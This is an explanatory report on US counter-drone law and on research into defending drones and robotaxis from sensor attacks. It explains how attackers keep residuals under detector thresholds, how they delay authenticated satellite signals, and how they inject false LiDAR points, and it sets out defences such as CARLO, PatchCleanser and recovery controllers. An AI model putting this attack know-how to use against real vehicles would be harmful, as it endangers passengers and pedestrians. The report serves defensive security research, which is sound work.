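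Electronic interference can break several other laws. Section 333 of the Communications Act prohibits deliberate interference with licensed or authorised radio communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) adds that spoofing and hacking a drone may violate laws on satellite operations and computer fraud. Even listening to a drone's control signals may count as illegal interception.

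These laws also applied to local police for years. Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could lawfully bring down a drone, and they could not meet demand. CSIS reports that stadiums and other venues had asked for federal help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times.

The SAFER SKIES Act, passed that month, gave state and local police and prison officers the power to disable drones that pose a credible threat. An interim rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 sets the conditions. Officers who only detect drones and warn pilots can qualify online. Those who disable drones must complete a two-week residential course, or a shorter one if they work only at prisons and jails. They may use only approved technology and must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within five minutes of switching on a system that can disable drones. Their agency must report the effects, including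 any unintended ones, within 48 hours of using the system against a drone.

Few officers can use the new power so far. By 1 July the FBI's school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. The power expires on 31 December 2031, according to a July 2026 order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

That order gave qualifying police forces permission to transmit on the necessary frequencies for 180 days, which end in late December 2026 if counted from the order's release on 2 July. The commission's staff also ruled that trained police share the federal government's exemption from Section 333. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, challenged this ruling in August, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). It argues that the FCC cannot exempt local police because Congress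 did not do so in the SAFER SKIES Act. It also wants limits on jamming that could disrupt ordinary phones, and proposes starting with a monitored pilot programme.

CTIA has a commercial interest in protecting its members' networks, but its technical concern is reasonable. A jammer that an officer aims at a drone also affects other signals nearby, and someone there may need to call an ambulance. AAAE's *Airport Alert* (2026) records that the airport association also commented on the interim rule in September. The rule was already in force, but the government can still change it in the final version.

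None of this gives private companies or householders permission to disable a drone. A stadium owner must still call qualified police or a federal agency, and a delivery company whose drones are jammed may not jam anyone in return. A company may test jammers on its own equipment if it has an experimental licence and does not disturb anyone else. The FCC's July ruling covers only tests of counter-drone systems, or of resistance to them, for government use, so a delivery company testing how its own fleet copes with a jammer does not clearly qualify.

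## What theory and tests show about defences

Police can act against an attacker only after someone has noticed the attack and traced it. A defence built into the vehicle works the same way whoever the attacker is, so it is especially valuable against anonymous attackers. Researchers have proved exact limits for some of these defences, but only under assumptions that a real vehicle may not meet.

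### What an attacker can do without raising an alarm

A vehicle can check a sensor by monitoring the residual *r*(*k*), which is the difference between reading number *k* and the value the vehicle predicted. Noise, wind and imperfect models produce small residuals even without an attack, so a detector has to tolerate some error. If it raises an alarm only when a single residual exceeds a limit, an attacker can keep every residual just below that limit for the whole journey.

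A stronger detector adds up the excess over time:

*S*(*k* + 1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

alarm if *S* > *τ*

Here *b* is an allowance for ordinary error and *τ* is the alarm threshold. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long period of small errors does not let an attacker introduce more error later before the alarm is triggered. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses a detector of this form, with residuals measured from a planned path.

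The formula limits what an undetected attacker can do. Each new total is at least *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*. Adding this up over *K* steps, from a starting total of zero or more, gives:

*S*(*K*) ≥ sum of |*r*| − *Kb*

If there has been no alarm, *S*(*K*) is at most *τ*, so:

sum of |*r*| ≤ *Kb* + *τ*

With *b* = 0.02 metres, *τ* = 0.5 metres and *K* = 100, the residuals can add up to at most 100 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 2.5 metres.

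This limits the residual but not the error in the vehicle's position. The model bases each prediction partly on earlier readings, so once false readings have shifted its estimate, further false readings can match its predictions while the vehicle is well off course. The limit also grows with time. At ten readings a second, 100 steps take 10 seconds, and after ten minutes the permitted total is 120.5 metres.

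Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, worked out when the error in the estimate itself stays within a limit. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls every sensor and knows the model and the detector. In one dimension, and ignoring noise, their result reduces to:

next error = *a* × present error + push

The push is the error an attacker can add at each step without setting off an alarm, and *a* is the factor that multiplies the existing error at each step. Suppose the push is 2 centimetres. If *a* is 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 20 centimetres. If *a* is 1, the error reaches 2 metres after 100 steps and keeps growing. If *a* is 1.05, it passes 50 metres in the same 100 steps. Murguia and Ruths proved a limit on the error only for systems in which errors fade, and tested it on a simulated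 chemical reactor. A car's position is closer to the case where *a* is 1, because a car that has drifted sideways does not return to its lane unless a sensor the attacker has not compromised detects the error.

Their analysis also shows the benefit of adding up residuals. For two measured quantities and a false-alarm rate of 1 to 10 per cent, their formula implies that the worst-case error is about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large with a detector that checks each reading separately as with one that adds up residuals.

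A lower threshold would restrict the attacker further but cause more false alarms. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, therefore propose judging a detector by the damage an undetected attack can do at a given rate of false alarms. The false-alarm rate has to be extremely low for a robotaxi fleet. If a detector checks ten times a second and gives one false alarm per million checks, a single car would have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 4,000 cars on the road would have one every 25 seconds.

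A detector can also check the direction of the residuals. Noise pushes readings both ways, so if each direction is equally likely, 20 residuals in a row will all fall on one chosen side by chance in about one in a million sequences. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds such a check, which prevents an attacker from pushing readings steadily to one side. An attacker who knows about it can still alternate large errors in the useful direction with tiny ones in the other, so the check slows the attack but does not stop it.

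### Drones and rovers led off course

Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), at the University of British Columbia, showed in *Out of Control* that attackers could exploit this tolerance on real vehicles. They attacked a drone, a small ground rover and several simulated vehicles. Two kinds of detector monitored the vehicles, one using the residuals of a Kalman filter. Both allowed for wind, friction and sensor noise, and neither detected the attacks.

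In the first attack, the researchers added small errors to the readings and kept the total error below the alarm threshold. In the second, they briefly delayed readings from the gyroscope. They started the third when a drone changed from steady flight to landing, because the detectors predicted such changes poorly and needed looser limits. An automated procedure estimated the limits from five to seven observed missions.

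*Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020) extends the tests to eight systems, three of them real. One drone finished more than 160 metres off course on a 5-kilometre mission, as it would with a steady heading error of less than 2 degrees. A delivery drone could therefore miss its address by several houses without triggering an alarm. The delays lengthened some rover missions by more than 65 per cent and some drone missions by more than 30 per cent. The attack during landing could cause a crash.

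Dash and colleagues assumed that these attackers could read the vehicle's control data, copy its software and replace some of its libraries. That is far more access than a stranger with a loudspeaker or a false satellite signal would have. The results show that the detectors have a weakness, but are poor evidence that a passer-by could exploit it.

UBC reports that the team suggested countering the attack with limits that adjust automatically to conditions. A drone could apply a strict limit in calm, steady flight and a looser one in gusts. The attacker would have less room most of the time, but could wait for windy weather.

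### Recovering the true position from corrupted sensors

Detection only establishes that something is wrong. To continue safely, the vehicle also has to work out its true state, such as its position and speed, even though some of its sensors may be giving false readings.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that a system's true state can be recovered from its sensor readings only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Suppose four sensors measure a vehicle's position, and two of them give a position 10 metres from the one the other two give. Either pair could be false, and no algorithm can determine which. Adding a fifth sensor that the attacker doesn't control would give three matching readings of the true position.

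If an attacker controls up to *q* sensors, the vehicle can reliably work out its state only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. Otherwise the attacker can alter the readings so that they fit both states equally well. This condition is stricter than simply having more than 2*q* sensors. The sensors do not all have to measure the same thing, because the vehicle can combine readings taken over time with a model of its own motion.

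The proof assumes that the model is linear, exactly known and free of noise. The attacker may send any values but must keep to the same set of sensors, and the defender does not know which sensors these are. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems of this kind can withstand the maximum number of corrupted sensors, but "almost all" refers to systems whose coefficients are chosen without restriction. Real sensors are more specialised. For example, a drone may carry five sensors, of which only the satellite receiver measures absolute position outdoors. If an attacker controls that receiver, the other four, which measure rotation, acceleration, air pressure and heading, cannot restore the position.

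Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition to nonlinear systems, which describe a turning vehicle better. Noise makes exact recovery impossible. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) shows that the best accuracy that can be guaranteed is what the unattacked sensors alone would give if the attacker had corrupted the most damaging set of sensors.

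Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, claims to recover the state even when the attacker controls half of the sensors or more. His first theorem proves only that the true state is in a list of candidates. In one example, two of three sensors are false and the list has three different entries, with nothing to show which is right. His first recovery method therefore looks for a value that appears more than once, which works if the false readings differ from each other. If two of four sensors give the same false position, the true and false values each appear twice, so the limit of one half still holds against an attacker who coordinates the false readings.

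### Authenticated satellite signals

Authenticating satellite signals is valuable because the satellite receiver is often the only source of absolute position. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began an operational authentication service for civil users in July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short code computed from a secret key, and broadcasts the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a sequence that Galileo has digitally signed, then recomputes the code and compares it with the one it received. To compute a valid code, a forger would need the key before its release. The code has 40 bits, so a single random guess has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of being right.

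The receiver needs an independent clock that is accurate to within tens of seconds. Otherwise an attacker could forge data with a key that Galileo has already released. Buildings can also block parts of the message, so authentication takes longer in cities. The operator must then either use unverified data or go without.

An attacker can get around the service without forging anything, by recording genuine signals and retransmitting them with a delay. These signals still pass the check because the code protects only the content of the message, while the receiver calculates its position from the time at which the signals arrive. Each microsecond of delay adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite. To choose the false position, the attacker has to delay the satellites' signals separately, which is harder than broadcasting a simple counterfeit. The service also does nothing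 against jamming. There appear to be no public figures on how many real attacks it has stopped, but it should make simple counterfeits much less useful against receivers that accept only authenticated data.

### Radar that is harder to predict

Ordinary objects cannot add a digital signature to the echoes they reflect, but a radar can make its own signal difficult to copy. In BlueFMCW, a design by Moon and colleagues, the radar divides its transmission into pieces and sends them at randomly ordered frequencies. With eight pieces, there are 40,320 possible orders. The radar then reassembles the echoes to preserve resolution. In simulation, the design reduced both spoofing and interference from other radars, but it requires more complex processing.

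Shoukry and colleagues proposed a different test in 2015. At random moments the sensor stops transmitting, and if it still receives a signal, somebody else must be sending it. They tried it on active sensors, including a magnetic wheel-speed sensor, but not on car radar. A year later, Shin and colleagues showed that an attacker with faster electronics could notice the pause and stop transmitting before the sensor detected the false signal.

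Randomising a sensor's signal is a good defence against false transmitters but a poor one against attackers who reflect the sensor's own signal. In 2023 Vennam and colleagues presented mmSpoof, a device that reflects a radar's wave and alters it to create a false distance and speed. The device does not have to predict the signal, because the radar supplies it. The moving mirror in *MirrorDrift* defeats LiDAR pulse fingerprinting in the same way.

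### Checking whether a LiDAR object is possible

Another kind of check tests whether a detected object could exist, regardless of where the signal came from. Sun and colleagues had shown that detectors will detect a car from far too few laser points. They then designed two defences based on a rule the detectors had not learned, that a solid car blocks the laser.

The first defence, CARLO, examines every car that an existing detector reports. It starts with a quick test:

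share passing through = points behind the car ÷ all points in that direction

Suppose 600 laser pulses travel towards a reported car. If the car is real, perhaps 30 of them (5 per cent) reach something behind it, for example through the windows. If it consists of 60 false points, the other 540 pulses (90 per cent) pass through it. In unclear cases, CARLO runs a slower test that measures how much of the space inside the supposed car the laser has shown to be empty. The quick test takes about 5 milliseconds per object and the slow one about 100. Most objects need only the quick test, so the average is about 8.5 milliseconds.

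The second defence, SVF, is a redesigned detector with two networks. The first network works from the LiDAR's own viewpoint, where gaps and blocked views are easiest to recognise, and scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The second network uses those scores to detect objects in three dimensions.

| | No defence | CARLO | SVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | About 80% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
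| Attack success with 200 false points | Over 95% | Under 9.5% | Under 4.5% |
| Normal accuracy, PointPillars detector | 76.9% | 78.6% | 74.1% |
| Normal accuracy, PointRCNN detector | 78.6% | 78.6% | 76.6% |

The accuracy figures are for cars in the KITTI recordings that are rated moderately difficult to detect. CARLO slightly improved one detector because it also removed ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a car. About one in 200 of the objects it rejected was a real vehicle. All of these were at least 40 metres away, which Sun and colleagues consider too far to affect the car's immediate driving. SVF makes the detector somewhat less accurate and requires the company to retrain it.

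Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defences. Against CARLO, the attacker tried to make the detector draw a smaller box around the false car, which would leave less empty space inside it. Against SVF, the attacker tried to raise the scores of the false points. Neither attack worked. The false points' average score never rose above 0.2, while points on real vehicles averaged about 0.73. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the attack methods the designers tried, with at most 200 points in a narrow sector.

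Attackers have since gained more control over LiDAR. The radio method in *PhantomLiDAR* injected more than 16,000 points into one unit, whereas Sun and colleagues estimate that a real car close ahead returns about 2,000. If an attacker could arrange enough of those points into a dense, solid-looking car, few pulses would appear to pass through it and both of CARLO's tests could accept it. Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack, which places false points in line with a real car, evaded existing defences against LiDAR spoofing. A false car behind a real one, where the laser cannot reach, is hard to disprove because the LiDAR cannot measure whether that space is empty.

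CARLO also does not protect against hiding attacks. It checks only objects that the detector has reported, so it never checks a pedestrian the detector has missed.

### What fusion can and cannot add

Hallyburton and colleagues found that the earlier LiDAR attacks could not disrupt systems that combined LiDAR with a camera, but their own attack succeeded against all the fusion systems they tested. Fusion therefore protects against attackers who ignore the camera, but much less against those who plan for it. Khan and colleagues' review found no defences that accounted for consistency between sensors.

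The benefit also depends on what the software does when sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each of three sensors, independently of the others. The table shows how often the attack would succeed under three rules for braking.

| The car brakes if | False obstacle causes braking | Real obstacle goes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects an obstacle | 27.1% | 0.1% |
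| At least two do | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 27.1% |

No rule is best in both columns. A car that stops whenever any one sensor raises an alarm is very unlikely to hit a hidden pedestrian, but almost anybody can stop it with a false alarm. Requiring two sensors to agree seems a sensible compromise while all three work. If fog disables the camera, both remaining sensors must detect an obstacle, so an attacker can hide it by deceiving either one.

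Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, describe industry practice for defending against GPS spoofing and attacks on LiDAR and radar as relatively mature. Researchers published successful LiDAR attacks in 2025 and 2026, so this assessment looks optimistic, at least for sensors whose readings are not checked against another source.

### Guarantees against patches

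Most defences against adversarial patches are tested only against known attacks, so a new patch may defeat them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer for a particular image. PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues presented in 2022, provides this guarantee by covering parts of the image.

The software makes many copies of an image and puts a blank mask in a different place on each. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one must cover the whole patch wherever it is. If the classifier gives the same answer for every copy, the software accepts that answer. If the classifier gives a different answer for some copies, the software tries a second mask in different places on each of those copies. If the answer for one of them stays the same wherever the second mask goes, the software accepts it. Otherwise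 it keeps the majority answer.

The proof assumes that the classifier would give the right answer for the clean image under every possible pair of masks. It then gives the right answer for the copy whose first mask hides the patch, wherever the second mask goes. If the patch causes a wrong answer for another copy, a second mask that hides the patch corrects it. The software therefore always ends with the right answer, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works.

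On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly. For 62.1 per cent of all images, it could guarantee the right answer against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. Its main drawback is computing time. With 36 mask positions, even an untouched image needs 36 runs of the classifier, which is a lot for a car that has to process many images a second.

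The guarantee also covers only one patch of limited size on a still image, whereas Eykholt and colleagues put stickers in several places on a stop sign. Xiang and colleagues later adapted the idea to object detectors, but their guarantee covers only attacks that hide an object from the detector. Neither guarantee covers a legible written command or a printed poster that looks like a traffic sign. A defence against written commands needs to judge what the words mean in their surroundings.

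Of the 115 papers on defences that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues counted, only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems, and the other 82 dealt with computer vision in general. They also argue that a usable defence must run in real time, adapt to new attacks, need few resources and make decisions that engineers can understand. PatchCleanser's proof is easy to understand, but the method takes a lot of computation. Simpler filters tend to be faster but have no guarantee.

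### Recovery after an alarm

If a drone detects an attack in mid-air, landing at once may be safe over a field but not over a motorway, and it ends the delivery. Dash and colleagues at UBC, who had previously worked on attacking detectors, therefore began designing ways for the drone to continue its flight.

PID-Piper, a system from 2021, runs a second controller alongside the normal one. The second controller is trained on how the vehicle should behave and takes over when their outputs differ too much. In tests on six vehicle systems, three of them real, the vehicles completed their missions in 83 per cent of attacks. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) adds a step that identifies which sensors are giving false readings. The vehicle replaces those readings with estimates based on data from before the attack and keeps using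 the other sensors. It recovered vehicles in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Neither system ensures that a recovering drone still obeys its limits on height, speed and forbidden areas. *SpecGuard* (2024) trains the recovery controller to obey these limits. It succeeded in 92 per cent of attacks, without a crash, and added about 15 per cent to the computing load on real vehicles.

Estimates based on old data soon become inaccurate. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the calculated position is wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 90 metres after a minute. This kind of recovery suits a short attack, or a drone that only has to reach a safe landing place. A false alarm makes the drone stop using a sensor that was working.

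An attacker who knows about the recovery system can avoid triggering it by keeping the attack below the alarm threshold, because recovery begins only after an alarm. The best defence against a slow attack is an independent measurement of position, for example from visual navigation.

### Limits on bookings and help for passengers

Operators can defend a fleet without improving any sensor. A limit on the number of cars heading for one street would have prevented the crowding in San Francisco's mass booking. With a limit of five cars per street, 50 pranksters would have to spread out over ten streets, and their cars would cause much less disruption. But a strict limit would also make people leaving a concert wait, because their bookings look much like a prank. The company could direct them to several pick-up points instead.

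One possible design for protecting passengers under attack would let trained remote staff authorise the car to move slowly in any direction that its sensors show to be clear. This would help when one person is holding the front bumper and the road behind is empty, but two attackers could defeat it by standing at opposite ends of the car. Operators would have to test the design with actors on a closed track, and none appears to have published such a test.

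### Remote assistance under load

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested remote assistance under load. Traffic lights failed across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service. It later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more readily.

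Nobody attacked the cars, but an attacker who caused many requests at once would exploit the same weakness. If 70 agents each handle one request a minute and 100 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute and reaches 600 after 20 minutes. If removing unnecessary requests cut the total by a third, about 67 would arrive each minute, which the agents could handle. Waymo's planned change would reduce requests in this way. It also has a security drawback, because a car that sends fewer confirmation requests relies more on its sensor data.

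Operators could also rank requests by danger, so that a car blocking a tram or carrying a frightened passenger gets help before one waiting in a side street. An attacker who wanted every request to look urgent would have to interfere with many cars in dangerous places, which is harder to do unseen.

### Repairing a fleet in stages

A company that discovers a flaw wants to repair every car immediately, but a faulty repair could stop the whole fleet. Updating a few cars first limits that risk, but the others stay vulnerable for longer. If a company with 4,000 cars has updated 40 by the end of the first day and 400 by the end of the second, 3,960 are still vulnerable after one day and 3,600 after two.

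How quickly a company should release a repair depends on how easily others can copy the attack. The company has time to test the repair carefully if the attack needs rare equipment, but not if it works from a phone. Until the repair is ready, the company can switch off the affected function or avoid the streets where the attacks occur. It also has to check that the repair still works after every restart, as GM's network block failed to do.

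### When to stop and when to continue

Better detection does not settle what a vehicle should do when it is unsure. A simple rule is to stop if:

chance of danger × cost of a crash > chance of no danger × cost of an unnecessary stop

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.01 per cent. This rule makes sense for one car on an ordinary day, but it makes the car very easy to immobilise, because an attacker only has to push the car's estimate of that chance above 0.01 per cent.

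The calculation changes if unnecessary stops become frequent or dangerous. Stopping on a motorway can cause a crash, and stopping outside a hospital can delay an ambulance. If such a risk made an unnecessary stop 100 times as harmful, the car should stop only when the chance of danger reached about 1 per cent. Setting the threshold that high everywhere would make pranks less effective, but it would also increase the risk to a real child in the road.

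Slowing down avoids part of this choice. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs about 5 from 30 km/h. Including half a second of reaction time, the stopping distances are about 28 and 9 metres. If an attacker hid a pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away, the slower car could still stop in time. If there was no pedestrian, it would keep moving, and the attack would cause a delay instead of a blockage. This works only if the car detects a problem with its sensors while the pedestrian is still hidden, so it depends on detectors like those that UBC evaded.

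A drone has fewer choices because it cannot wait safely in the air for long. If it lands whenever its position is in doubt, an attacker can choose roughly where it comes down. If it always continues, it may be following a false position. A drone with a second source of position can fly on to a surveyed landing site, which is usually better than landing immediately or continuing regardless.

Operators can also limit the harm by keeping stops short. A car that resumes 20 seconds after interference ends causes a small delay, while one that waits 20 minutes for a technician blocks the street. If the LiDAR units that Jin and colleagues shut down with radio signals could check their own lasers and restart safely, the same attack would stop a car for much less time.
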